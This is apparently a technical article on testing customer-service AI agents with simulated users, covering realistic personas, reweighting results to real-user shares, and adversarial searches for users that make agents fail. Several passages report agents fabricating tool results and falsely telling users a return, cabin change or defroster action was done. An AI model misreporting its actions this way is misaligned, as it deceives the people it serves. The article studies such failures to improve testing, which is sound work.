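In each round, simulated users with the new personas talk to an agent, and a script reduces each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and the share of polite phrases. The program gets two scores. *Human-likeness* comes from a classifier trained to tell real customers' numbers from those of the default simulated user. *Coverage* measures whether the personas span the range of real customers without going outside it. Without the coverage score, the search could settle on one convincing character, or on odd behaviour that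 the classifier mislabels as human. A language model then reads the best and worst conversations, writes a critique, and rewrites the program's code. The search runs for up to 70 rounds.

For the customer-service tasks, the real customers were the participants Zhou, Sun and colleagues had recruited for tau-bench. The evolved programs produced instructions such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. On retail tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the user, human-likeness rose from 0.11 to 0.66, while real people scored 0.96. Asking a model for ten personas scored 0.28. Average message length fell from 54.6 words to 11.4, close to the human average of 9.2. A second search that started from four purely cooperative behaviours reached similar scores, so the difficult behaviour didn't depend on the researchers including it at the start.

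Sixteen annotators read retail conversations and judged 80.4% of the Persona Policies users to be human, compared with 80.0% of the real people and 46.5% of the default simulated users. The personas sounded about as human as real people, but in Kantharuban and Mueller's test they moved the success rate further from the rate with real people.

The researchers also used the personas for training. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, one on successful conversations with default simulated users only and the other on a mixture that included Persona Policies users. Then 36 people held 239 chats with the two agents. Task success was 29.5% for the first agent and 36.4% for the second, a difference of 6.9 percentage points. The "+23%" in the abstract is the relative gain over the agent trained on default users, not over an untrained agent.

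With roughly 120 chats per agent, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the gain could be due to chance. In a task-by-task comparison, the odds of success doubled. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. Even if the gain is real, it doesn't prove that the personas are realistic, because practice with any varied set of users might have helped as much. The study had no third agent trained on varied but unrealistic users.

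The absolute numbers may matter more to a tester. In simulation, agents trained with the personas completed 65% to 75% of tasks with default users. With real people, the figure was 36.4%. The live study presented the tasks differently and cut off any chat in which a reply took over 90 seconds, so users' behaviour doesn't explain the whole drop.

### Reweighting the results to match real users

A varied set of users is not an average-case set unless each kind of user appears about as often as in real use. The coverage score measures whether every real customer has a similar persona, but it doesn't account for these proportions. If one in ten personas is furious but only one in a hundred real customers is, a plain average over personas gives furious customers ten times too much weight.

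Testers can correct this after the rollouts. They sort the users into types, work out each type's share of the suite, q, and its share of real users, p, and give every rollout of that type the weight w = p/q. With y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the corrected success rate over n rollouts is

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i$$

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports that the agent trained with personas succeeded on 75% of retail tasks with default users, 40% with confused users and 20% with impatient users. Suppose a tester runs 100 rollouts and includes many difficult users to study them. The rollout counts and the real shares of each user type below are invented.

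| User type | Rollouts | Successes | Share of real users | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 30 | 80% | 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 |
| Confused | 30 | 12 | 15% | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5 |
| Impatient | 30 | 6 | 5% | 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17 |

The agent succeeded in 48 of the 100 rollouts. Weighting these successes gives 30 × 2 + 12 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.17 = 67, so the estimated success rate in real use is 67%. The unweighted rate of 48% depends on the mix of test users the company chose.

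The correction costs precision, because the estimate now rests mainly on the 40 default rollouts. A common approximation for the effective number of rollouts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which here gives about 59. The suite estimates the average about as well as 59 rollouts drawn from the real mix would. In exchange, the tester has 30 rollouts with impatient users instead of the five or so that a real mix would have supplied.

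Reweighting can't supply users who were never in the suite, such as customers who write in a language that no simulated user used. It also works only if each type of user brings the same mix of tasks in the suite as in real life. Suppose the agent's 40% success rate with confused users is the average of 60% on simple requests and 20% on complicated ones, in equal numbers. If 90% of confused customers actually have a complicated request, the agent will help only 24% of the group. To correct for this, the tester would have to weight combinations of user and task, many of which will have only a handful of rollouts.

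The real shares need checking as well. A company would normally get them by running a classifier over past conversations, but a small error rate badly distorts the shares of rare types. Say 5% of customers are impatient, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25% of customers, almost twice the true share. If people label a few hundred of the same conversations, the company can estimate both error rates and use them to recover the true 5%.

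## Worst-case sets: difficult users designed in advance

An average-case set contains too few difficult users to show how well an agent copes with them. For a worst-case set, testers write such users and run as many rollouts with them as they need.

### From a failure mode to a scenario

Testers list the ways the agent might fail, then look for users who would cause each failure. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) concerns agents that make something up when they can't do what the user asks. Its four hand-written users each apply a different kind of pressure. The one who provoked the most fabrications gets the agent to confirm that it can look up a bill, then insists that it do so. Another answers each fabrication with plausible counter-evidence. In one condition, this user provoked fewer open fabrications, but the agent settled into a single coherent cover story. Testers may therefore need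 several users to expose one failure mode.

Zhang, Ling and colleagues make this step more systematic in *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*. They start with five failure modes they expect in language-model agents, then use greedy set cover to choose ten difficult characters that cover them. This method repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most remaining items. The researchers call these characters adversarial archetypes, but the characters belong in a worst-case set because the designers choose them in advance. The rest of each persona comes from a business's operating figures, which in the study were synthetic records of online sellers, built to match the statistical properties of real ones.

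Each persona also has seven adjustable personality dimensions. Changing a dimension often had a large effect on the conversation, but only 19% of the pairings of a dimension with a measured behaviour showed a strong linear relationship. A tester who raises impatience from medium to high can't assume that the simulated user will become proportionally more impatient, and should read some conversations at each level.

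A good agent must be able to pass whatever the user does. Goal preservation ensures this when the goal is achievable. When it isn't, the scenario has to define a correct refusal. In one task from *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), the agent has to find a column that doesn't exist in a list, and should tell the user it isn't there. Given impossible goals like this, agents sometimes invented buttons or skipped the impossible step. *TRACE* (2026) describes a test of an in-car assistant that needs the fan control to switch on the defroster properly, but that control has been removed. One agent skipped the fan and reported that the defroster was on, while another noticed the missing control and declined. To distinguish such agents, the outcome check has to cover what the agent told the user as well as what it changed.

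### Four kinds of uncooperative customer

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) took four behaviours from marketing research on awkward customers and records of chats with language models. They added these behaviours to tau-bench and to MultiWOZ, a collection of tasks such as booking trains and restaurants. The losses below are relative to success with cooperative users, averaged over the five models they tested.

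| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it | Loss on MultiWOZ | Loss on tau-bench | Typical agent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable services | Adds three requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat | 13% | 11% | Rereads the same documentation, or makes up tool results |
| Tangents | Adds off-topic remarks, and complains if the agent ignores them | 31% | 28% | Never makes the booking or change |
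| Impatience | May turn angry after a failure or delay, with a higher chance each time | 8% | 13% | Apologises much more often |
| Incomplete messages | Shortens a message drastically, or cuts it off partway | 24% | 11% | Makes up tool parameters |

Weak models heavily influence these averages. GPT-4.1-nano succeeded on only 12.0% of tau-bench tasks with cooperative users, so its drop to 6.8% with users who went on tangents counts as a 43% loss. The strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, fell from 45.5% to 39.5% with tangents and barely changed with impatient users or incomplete messages.

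To preserve the goal, Shim and colleagues split each brief into separate pieces of information and had a tracker record which ones the user had given. If a message was cut off, the tracker marked the lost part as unsent, so the user would mention it again. If the user tried to leave early, the simulator added whatever was missing. Another check stopped the user from hanging up while the agent was waiting to act. Hanging up at that point had spoiled the retail rollout in tau2-bench. The researchers reran any conversation flagged as still leaving something out. Only 37 of 1,230 were flagged, and about half of those were false alarms.

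The agents' errors are more useful to a developer than the averages. When services were unavailable, GPT-4.1-mini's repeated look-ups on MultiWOZ rose from 0.02 to 0.57 per conversation. The larger Qwen model rarely repeated a look-up, but its invented tool results rose from 0.33 to 1.13 per conversation. Incomplete messages hurt agents more on MultiWOZ than on tau-bench. On MultiWOZ, agents have to look up how each tool works, and they often guessed instead. The agent's prompt in tau-bench includes the full documentation, and agents almost never invented a parameter.

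The researchers suggest that impatient users caused failures because apologies used up each agent's 30 steps. Their figures support this only weakly. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-nano apologised more than any other model and did slightly better with impatient users than with cooperative ones, while the larger Qwen model apologised least and lost 11%. The step limit does explain part of the damage from tangents. With 50 steps, the smaller Qwen model's success with tangential users rose from 27% to 35%, still well below its 48% with cooperative users.

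The experiment also didn't let agents transfer customers to a human, a common response to difficult ones. In an earlier run of 240 rollouts, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative customers and 87 impatient ones. Because agents transferred customers so often, the researchers removed the transfer tool and the eight tasks where transferring was correct. An airline whose agent can transfer calls should keep the tool in its tests, since giving up too early may be the agent's main weakness.

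### Making the difficulty real without changing the goal

Describing a difficult user in the prompt often isn't enough to make a test harder. When Shim and colleagues told the model simulating the user to be impatient and send incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 92.4% of MultiWOZ tasks, about the same as with a cooperative user. It succeeded on 80.1% when the separate modules produced those behaviours.

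In *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared the start and end of ten-turn conversations and judged that the simulated users' prompted traits had faded in 94.3% of them. One trait could also mask another. When the prompt asked for both impatience and incoherence, annotators saw impatience in every conversation but incoherence in only 2.5%.

He and colleagues instead change the user model's internal activity. They take four pairs of replies that differ only in one trait, such as impatience, average the difference in the model's activations, and add a scaled version of that average to the activations as the model writes. The traits then held steady or grew stronger in about 77% of conversations. On retail tasks, GPT-5's success fell by 63% with impatient users and by 23% with sceptical ones. But on telecom and telehealth tasks, impatience harmed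 its performance least of the four traits tested, so testers can't use the same "worst" customer everywhere.

A user who stays difficult can put the goal at risk. In one example, a customer wants to downgrade several business-class bookings. The instructions describe the customer as angry but willing to cooperate, yet the altered user argues about giving the booking details. The agent's last tool call sets the cabin to business, but the agent reports a change to economy, and the user ends the conversation. The false report is the agent's fault, but a tester would have to read the whole trajectory to know how much of the failure came from the user.

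*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by randomly deleting sentences from the simulated user's messages before they reach the agent, which leaves the user's knowledge and goal unchanged. With about 40% of sentences missing, the success rate of a small Qwen model trained on tau2-bench's retail tasks dropped from 53.9% to 41.2%. In separate booking tasks, telling agents that replies might be incomplete made them ask questions five times as often after a gap but had almost no effect on success.

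Difficult behaviour should also depend on what the agent does. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) show a problem with training a simulator on old conversations labelled by how they ended. If "frustrated" customers were frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful, the simulator will produce angry replies even to a flawless new agent. They recommend specifying a trait, such as low patience, and rules for how the user reacts, so that frustration can grow or disappear. Shim and colleagues' impatient user works this way, getting angry only after a failure or delay.

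### Combining difficulties

Real customers can be difficult in several ways at once. *ECom-Bench* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of mood, patience and clarity on 20 customer-service tasks from online shops selling furniture and home appliances. GPT-4o was the agent, and another language model, Qwen-Max, played the customer.

| Mood | Patience | Style | Mean success | pass^3 |
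|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | High | Clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry | High | Clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Calm | Low | Clear | 48.1% | 20% |
| Calm | High | Vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry | Low | Clear | 46.6% | 25% |
| Angry | High | Vague | 45.0% | 30% |
| Calm | Low | Vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry | Low | Vague | 40.0% | 10% |

A customer who is angry, impatient and vague lowers mean success by 18.3 points, less than the 26.8-point sum of the separate effects (3.3 for anger, 10.2 for impatience and 13.3 for vagueness). On pass^3, impatience and vagueness each lower the score by 10 points, but the agent still scores 20% with a calm customer who has both traits. The score falls to 10% only when the customer is angry as well.

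Such patterns may well be noise. With 20 tasks, a pass^3 of 30% means the agent solved six tasks every time, and 10% means it solved two. Six out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 52%, and two out of 20 with about 3% to 30%. Even if the agent lost four tasks and gained none with the most difficult customer, chance would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. Wang and colleagues also picked the 20 tasks from a set of 53 because personas affected them strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller across the whole set.

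They attribute the effect of low patience to customers leaving before giving the agent the information it needed. Real customers do leave, but such a scenario is fair only if a quick agent could have finished before the customer left.

Shim and colleagues have more data on combinations, with 628 rollouts for each type of user on tau-bench. Impatience alone lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.4 points and incomplete messages alone by 0.1, but a user with both lowered it by 7.4. On MultiWOZ, the same pair lowered the score by 12.6 points, about twice the sum of the separate losses. Combining tangents with unavailable requests lowered scores by about the sum of the separate losses, or slightly less. A suite that tests difficulties one at a time would have missed much of the harm done by impatient users who send incomplete messages.

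*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* concludes that the effects of persona and vagueness are additive, but its figures only partly support this. Replacing a short, direct request with a vague one lowered success by 17 points for a tech-savvy user but by 25 for an error-prone one.

### What a worst-case score proves

A low score identifies a weakness if the user kept to the goal and the agent does better on the same tasks with an easy user. Low scores can also help developers find a remedy. In the study of online sellers, a plain agent failed with 61% of the adversarial personas, and one prompted to reason step by step failed with 50%. Agents that kept an explicit record of their beliefs about the state of the conversation reached the goal 75–77% of the time. Zhang, Ling and colleagues found about the same advantage over the plain agent with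 stronger and weaker models, and they chose that design based on the results.

Shim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on successful conversations with cooperative users. It then succeeded 91.6% of the time with such users but 61.2% of the time with users who requested unavailable services, a weakness that testing with cooperative users alone would have missed. Adding difficult users to the training data raised the success rate for unavailable-service requests to 85.7%.

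The new score is encouraging for those requests, but it covers only difficulties the designers had thought of, and the model had by then practised on all four. In their reading, Shim and colleagues also found customers who commit fraud or retaliate against a company, and users who write toxic messages. They left these out, partly for ethical reasons, so their test doesn't measure how an agent would handle a fraudulent refund claim. An adversarial search can find failures that nobody foresaw, but it is also limited by what testers allow it to vary.

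### Weighting rare but severe cases

The failure rate in service counts every failure equally, so a rare situation hardly affects it. But failures differ in the harm they do. If c(s) is the cost of a failure in situation s, the expected cost per traveller is

$$C = \sum_s p(s)\, f(s)\, c(s)$$

A rare case then gets more weight than its frequency alone would give it if the harm is severe. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could notice in time. For example, a traveller whose refund an agent wrongly refuses can still phone the airline, but if the agent cancels the ticket when the later flight is full, the traveller may have no way to get home.

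The choice of severity weights can decide the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. Their safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity of the violations. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%, although the first is arguably less safe. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard constraint.

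A hard limit on severe failures can't replace the success rate, because an agent that transferred every traveller to a human would meet the limit without helping anyone. Common, mild failures also matter, because a moderate harm becomes more serious when it reaches millions of people (*LLM Harms*, 2025).

Weighting failures by severity still requires knowing how often they happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither ordinary sampling nor a search for failures shows how common the rarest severe failures are. Hand-written scenarios don't show this either. An airline can still require its agent to look for a seat on a later flight before cancelling a ticket, even if it doesn't know how often that flight will be full.

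## Adversarial sets: searching for users who make an agent fail

Testers build an adversarial set with a program that invents users, runs them against one agent, and reworks the ones that cause failures. The program may find a user no agent could help or a chance failure that won't recur, so testers have to rule out both before attributing a failure to the agent.

### Difficult users and malicious users

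The users in an adversarial set are customers the airline should be able to serve. They may give the new date late, ask for a recap before every step, or describe a flight by its position in a list. A malicious user instead wants something the agent should refuse, such as a refund on someone else's ticket. The agent fails with a difficult customer if the rebooking doesn't go through, but it fails with a malicious user if the refund does, so a success rate that mixes the two means very little. Security tests, and audits for misconduct such as those run with Petri, therefore need their own scenarios and checks.

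### Lowering success without changing the goal

Engineers ran this kind of search on simulated cars years before anyone tried it on language-model agents. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues drove a simulated car past parked vehicles and a jaywalking pedestrian. They scored each run based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, with a positive score if the car stayed clear and a negative score if it hit something. An optimiser then varied the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions to find scores near zero, where a slow collision only just happened or was only just avoided. Those runs show designers where safe behaviour ends. The researchers also stress the need to separate avoidable collisions from those in which a pedestrian or another car leaves no chance to react.

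For a conversational agent, the search varies the instructions π that tell the simulated user how to behave:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \Pr(\text{agent succeeds} \mid \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{user preserves the goal} \mid \pi) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The small tolerance ε allows for the mistakes a language model playing the user makes under any instructions. Nobody can solve this problem exactly, because each probability has to be estimated from rollouts and instructions written in English can't be adjusted by 5%, as a pedestrian's speed can. A language model therefore proposes changes to the instructions, and testers keep the versions that work.

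### How StressSim searches

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, published in October 2026, describes a method called StressSim. Its simulated user has three components, all run on gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. A tracker records the status of each part of the goal, a planner decides what the next message should do, and a generator writes the message. The search changes only the planner's instructions, which contain tactics such as holding back a detail until a certain stage. The facts of the task stay in a separate brief.

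Each task gets its own search:

1. A language model writes several variants of a starting instruction.
2. Each variant plays the user in one rollout and receives a score.
3. The best valid variants become parents. The language model reads each parent's score, the parts of the task that the agent missed, any validity faults and some of the dialogue, then writes new variants.
4. The new variants get one rollout each and compete with the old ones for a place in the next round.

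After four rounds and 20 rollouts, the variant with the highest score becomes the adversarial user for that task. The score is

$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta\,(1-C)$$

where S_j is 1 if the agent completed the j-th of m sub-tasks and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the user's behaviour was valid. For C to be 1, the user must have stated or confirmed every necessary fact before the agent supplied it. The user must also sound natural, stay consistent, let the task progress, avoid excessive repetition and really be pursuing the goal. Language models judge all of this.

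Suppose the rebooking has two sub-tasks, cancelling the old ticket and booking the new flight, and β is 5, the value used in the experiments. A user scores −1 if the agent completes both, −0.5 if it completes one, and 0 if it completes neither. A traveller who refuses to give the booking code also prevents both, but scores −5 for being invalid. Counting sub-tasks gives the search some of the information that distance gives in the driving tests, because a partial failure gets a different score from a full success. But the score doesn't measure harm. An agent that cancels the ticket and then finds the new flight full does more damage than one that does nothing, yet the user who gets the agent to do nothing scores higher.

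The researchers also tried β at 2 and 10. Variants rank the same at 2, 5 and 10, because each has only one rollout and a valid rollout always scores between −1 and 0, so any β above 1 puts every invalid variant below every valid one. With the agent kimi-k2.6 on the booking tasks of MultiWOZ, pass^4 was 0.340 at β = 2 and 0.420 at β = 10. The researchers interpret this difference as a trade-off between difficulty and validity, but it must come from chance, or from the effect of the printed score on the model that rewrites the instructions.

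### What StressSim found

The main experiment tested three agents on 50 tasks from each of three sources, with five valid rollouts per task. The comparison included the four hand-written users from Shim and colleagues, but the table shows only whichever one lowered pass^4 the most.

| Tasks | Agent | Ordinary user | Harshest hand-written user | StressSim user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
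| MultiWOZ | kimi-k2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 |
| tau-bench retail | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| tau-bench retail | kimi-k2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 |
| tau-bench retail | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| tau-bench airline | gpt-5.4-nano | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| tau-bench airline | kimi-k2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 |
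| tau-bench airline | gemini-3.8-flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 |

On retail tasks, gemini-3.8-flash fell from 0.320 to 0.100, the 69% drop quoted in the abstract. The abstract also quotes a 62% drop for gpt-5.6-sol, a larger OpenAI model that is missing from the main comparison. That figure comes from a separate retail-only experiment, where pass^4 fell from 0.296 to 0.112.

These are falls in the probability of four successes in a row. The researchers report an average fall of 70%, which matches the pass^4 figures excluding the agent that already scored zero. The mean success rate fell by only about 19% on average. For gemini-3.8-flash on retail tasks, the mean fell from 58.8% to 38.4%, so the agent still succeeded more than a third of the time with users designed to make it fail on a particular task.

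On MultiWOZ, a hand-written user who adds requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil lowered scores more than the search did. With this user, gemini-3.8-flash scored 0.160, compared with 0.620 for StressSim. The researchers note that this user clearly reduced goal preservation, citing the two agents with which only 80% and 84% of first attempts were valid. That didn't happen with gemini-3.8-flash, where 98% were valid, compared with 92% for the ordinary user. The scores in the table come only from valid conversations, because the researchers discarded invalid ones and retried until they had five valid ones. The search probably lowered scores less because StressSim's users aren't allowed to invent new demands, so it couldn't have produced this customer.

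The table's MultiWOZ baseline for gemini-3.8-flash looks wrong. If the agent had five rollouts on each of 50 tasks, a pass^4 of 0.916 would require a mean success rate of at least 96.4%, but the published mean is 94.0%. The size of the agent's drop on MultiWOZ is therefore uncertain.

### Whether the agent was at fault

One failure in the published transcripts can't be blamed on the customer's behaviour. A shopper wanted to return a kettle and a keyboard. The agent, kimi-k2.6, said the return was in the system and gave the refund amount, but it had only looked up the account and the order and had never called the tool that submits a return.

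Another case is less clear. The simulated user booked a restaurant for Sunday, then asked what time there was after 16:45 on Monday. The question was about a train, which the user hadn't mentioned. The agent, gpt-5.4-nano, moved the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. It should have asked what the user meant, but a human clerk might have been confused too. The simulator's design probably contributed, because the component that words each message receives only the plan for that message, not the conversation.

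Two people labelled 100 conversations to check the validity judge. The published error rates imply that the judge accepted 51 of them, of which one annotator rejected five and the other rejected three. These errors would be tolerable in an ordinary test but are more serious in a search. A user who makes the agent fail by cheating, without the judge noticing, gets the highest possible score and becomes a parent of the next generation, so the search keeps the errors that the judge is worst at catching.

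Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found such a blind spot when they planted faults in simulated users. Some existing composite scores rated users told to accept broken work above normal users. In an adversarial search, a user like that would approve the wrong flight and end the conversation politely, and the agent would fail the outcome check.

### One difficult persona for many tasks

StressSim tailors its simulated user to each task, so a tester can't tell whether the same behaviour would cause failures on other tasks. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPER, a method that searches for a single persona that makes an agent fail across a whole domain. The persona may not mention names, dates or amounts from any particular task.

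The researchers divide the tasks into search, ranking and test groups. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-5.5 reads conversations from the search tasks and rewrites a persona. If the new version lowers the agent's success on those tasks, the researchers try it on the ranking tasks. They reject it if the simulated user makes serious errors in more than 5% of the failed conversations. They keep up to three personas at a time, and can keep one because it causes failures on tasks where the others don't. They then run the persona with the lowest agent success rate on the ranking tasks against the test tasks for the first time, with three new rollouts per task. Conversations that hit the step limit don't count as failures during the search, so the search doesn't reward personas for stalling.

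With TIPER's personas, GPT-5.4's success rate fell in all 12 domains. In telecom it fell from 81.5% to 56.2%, a loss of 25.3 points (95% confidence interval 12 to 39). The evidence is weak in retail and airline, where the intervals for the losses (6.8 and 10.0 points) include zero. Few of the failures seem to be due to bad users, which a search like this could favor. Two people audited 150 of the failures and judged 148 of the tasks still valid. They found an identifiable agent error in 143 of those.

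Fixed users can make more errors that invalidate the task. Xie and colleagues also audited 872 conversations from the benchmark in which He and colleagues altered the user model's internal activity, and found such errors in 28% of them.

Strict checks also seem to help the search. When the researchers removed the check on the simulated user's errors, the loss in telecom shrank from 25.3 points to 10.5. The test scores leave out invalid conversations, so a persona that had learned to break tasks lost its advantage in testing. Xie and colleagues suggest that such tricks also transfer badly to new tasks.

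The result depends heavily on which model plays the persona. GPT-5.4 played the user during the search. The agent lost only 4.3 points when DeepSeek V4 Flash played the same telecom persona, and 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. Most of the weakness therefore came from pairing this persona with GPT-5.4. Developers should replay a persona with a second model before redesigning an agent around a failure it exposed.

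The hand-written customer that hurt performance so much on MultiWOZ had mixed effects here. With that user, GPT-5.4's success fell by 9.2 points in delivery and 5.3 in airline, but rose by 2.5 in telecom and 4.3 in retail. A user who is difficult for one set of tasks may be easy for another, which is the main argument for searching for difficult users. The results also depend on what the search rewards. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* evolves personas in much the same way but rewards human-likeness and coverage, so its search can select a persona that never causes a failure.

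### Branching from a saved conversation

Both methods start each conversation from the beginning, and much of the cost goes on repeating greetings and identity checks. DIVERT, the method that *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* introduced in April 2026, restarts from the middle instead:

1. Run some full conversations, and save the complete state before every user message. This includes the dialogue, the agent's memory, the databases and the simulated user's own state.
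2. Have a language model read a conversation and choose a *junction*, the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most.
3. Generate three alternative replies that keep to the user's purpose.
4. Convert the replies and the original message into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and pick the reply least similar to the original.
5. Restore the saved state and let the conversation continue from that reply.

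In the rebooking, the junction might be when the agent asks whether to cancel the old ticket. If the traveller originally said yes, they might instead ask whether the later flight still has a seat. The search looks for conversations that differ from those already tried. It never rewards failure, and counts the failures afterwards.

The researchers added the steps one at a time, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as both agent and user. Every version had 12 trajectories per task. The baseline ran 12 full conversations, and the others ran eight and added four branches.

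| Version | Failed trajectories per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversations only | 13.6 | 78 |
| Branches from a junction, user continues as usual | 15.1 | 75 |
| Branches with a newly written reply | 15.8 | 80 |
| Branches with the least similar of three replies | 16.2 | 81 |

More than half of the improvement in the first column appears as soon as the method branches, before it writes any new replies. This early gain comes largely from not generating the opening of the conversation again, and at that stage the method finds failures in fewer tasks than the baseline. The new replies raise the number of failing tasks to 81, three more than the baseline. These are averages over three domains with about 93 tasks each, so the baseline already found at least one failure in 84% of tasks. A stronger agent would leave more room to see whether branching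 finds failures that the baseline misses.

Several failed trajectories can come from the same error. DIVERT branches from each of the original conversations, including those that failed. If the agent had cancelled the wrong ticket before the junction, every branch could inherit that mistake and add another failed trajectory. To count the distinct errors, testers would have to find the first error in each failed trajectory.

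The simulated users also strayed from the purpose of their tasks. On the airline tasks, a language model judged that 28.12% of the original messages at the junctions and 25.27% of the replacements were off-purpose. DIVERT doesn't filter these messages out, so some of the failures it counts are the user's fault. How many depends on how much more often the agent fails when the user has strayed. In a hypothetical set of 100 branches, if 25 had an off-purpose message and the agent failed on 80% of those and 40% of the rest, 20 of the 50 reported failures would be doubtful.

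The similar rates suggest that drift doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, but they don't prove it, because a wrong message may do more damage when it is the one chosen to change the conversation. The true rate could also be lower, since the judge saw each message without the surrounding conversation, and a bare "yes, go ahead" can look unrelated to any purpose.

One airline example is close to the line between a difficult user and a malicious one. A traveller wanted to cancel a booking but couldn't prove that it was insured, and in the original conversation the agent didn't cancel it. In the branch, the traveller offered an insurance confirmation number, and the agent accepted it and cancelled the booking, although the airline's records showed no insurance. The agent should have trusted the records, so this is a real weakness. But unless the brief contained that number, the simulated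 user made it up, and a search with TIPER's rules would have discarded the conversation. In that case, the failure would belong in a test of how the agent handles false claims.

### Why a discovered failure needs fresh rollouts

A search that keeps every user variant with which the agent failed will select some because of chance failures. Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time with each of 20 variants. With one rollout per variant, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. The search will probably return a variant with which the agent failed in its only attempt, even though the true failure rate with that variant is 10%.

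Even when one of the 20 users is difficult, the search often misses it. If the agent fails 80% of the time with one variant and 10% of the time with each of the others, and the search picks at random among the variants that made the agent fail, it picks the difficult one only about a third of the time. In StressSim, a variant also keeps its first score for as long as it survives, so one that scored high by chance can stay at the top until the search ends.

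The remedy is to fix the chosen user's instructions and run new rollouts that play no part in the choice. TIPER does this on new tasks. StressSim's published scores use five valid rollouts of each chosen user. At most one of the five can come from the search, so the scores should be nearly free of this bias. If an agent fails all five new rollouts, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate with that user is at least 55%. The ordinary user needs the same number of rollouts, because an agent that fails half the time with the ordinary user may have no particular trouble with the chosen one.

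Software testers have a similar problem with flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) ran 137 tests already known to be flaky 100 times each on different hardware, and only 49 both passed and failed. A failure that doesn't recur may therefore still have been real. Reproducing a failure doesn't establish its cause either. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) notes that a flaky test can keep failing, and cites a study in which automatic reruns identified only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. Testers of agents should keep the trajectory of a failure whether or not it recurs. If an agent once told a customer that it had submitted a return when it hadn't, that error still happened, even if later successes suggest it is rare.

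### Why the failure rate doesn't apply to real users

An adversarial search looks for situations where the agent fails often but doesn't measure how common they are, so it can't give the failure rate in service. For example, the search might find a kind of traveller with whom an airline's agent fails 80% of the time. If one traveller in 10,000 behaves that way, the airline can expect less than one such failure per 10,000 travellers. If one in 20 does, it can expect 400.

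StressSim's averages are even further from a real rate, because each task has a different user chosen to be hard on that task, and no real group of customers is matched to tasks that way. A company that wants to know how much a discovered behaviour matters can check how often it appears in past conversations and add it to the average-case set in the same proportion.

The scores are also a poor way to compare agents, because each agent faced users found by its own search, and one search may have found harder users by chance. A fairer comparison runs both agents against all the users found for either, with fresh rollouts.

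### When the search finds nothing

An agent may do well in an adversarial search because it is reliable or because the search was too weak. With ordinary users, gpt-5.6-sol had a pass^4 of 0.296, which fell to 0.112 with users found by searching against gpt-5.6-sol itself. Users found by attacking other models had much less effect. Its pass^4 was 0.264 with those found for gpt-5.4-nano and 0.304 with those found for gemini-3.8-flash. A tester who tried only those two sets would have wrongly concluded that difficult users hardly affected this agent.

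A larger search budget can also change the result. For gemini-3.8-flash on retail tasks, doubling the search from 20 rollouts per task to 40 left pass^4 unchanged but lowered pass@4 from 0.668 to 0.568, so the longer search had found users with whom the agent failed more consistently. With one rollout per variant, the search also discards some effective users, since a user who makes the agent fail half the time has an even chance of being dropped.

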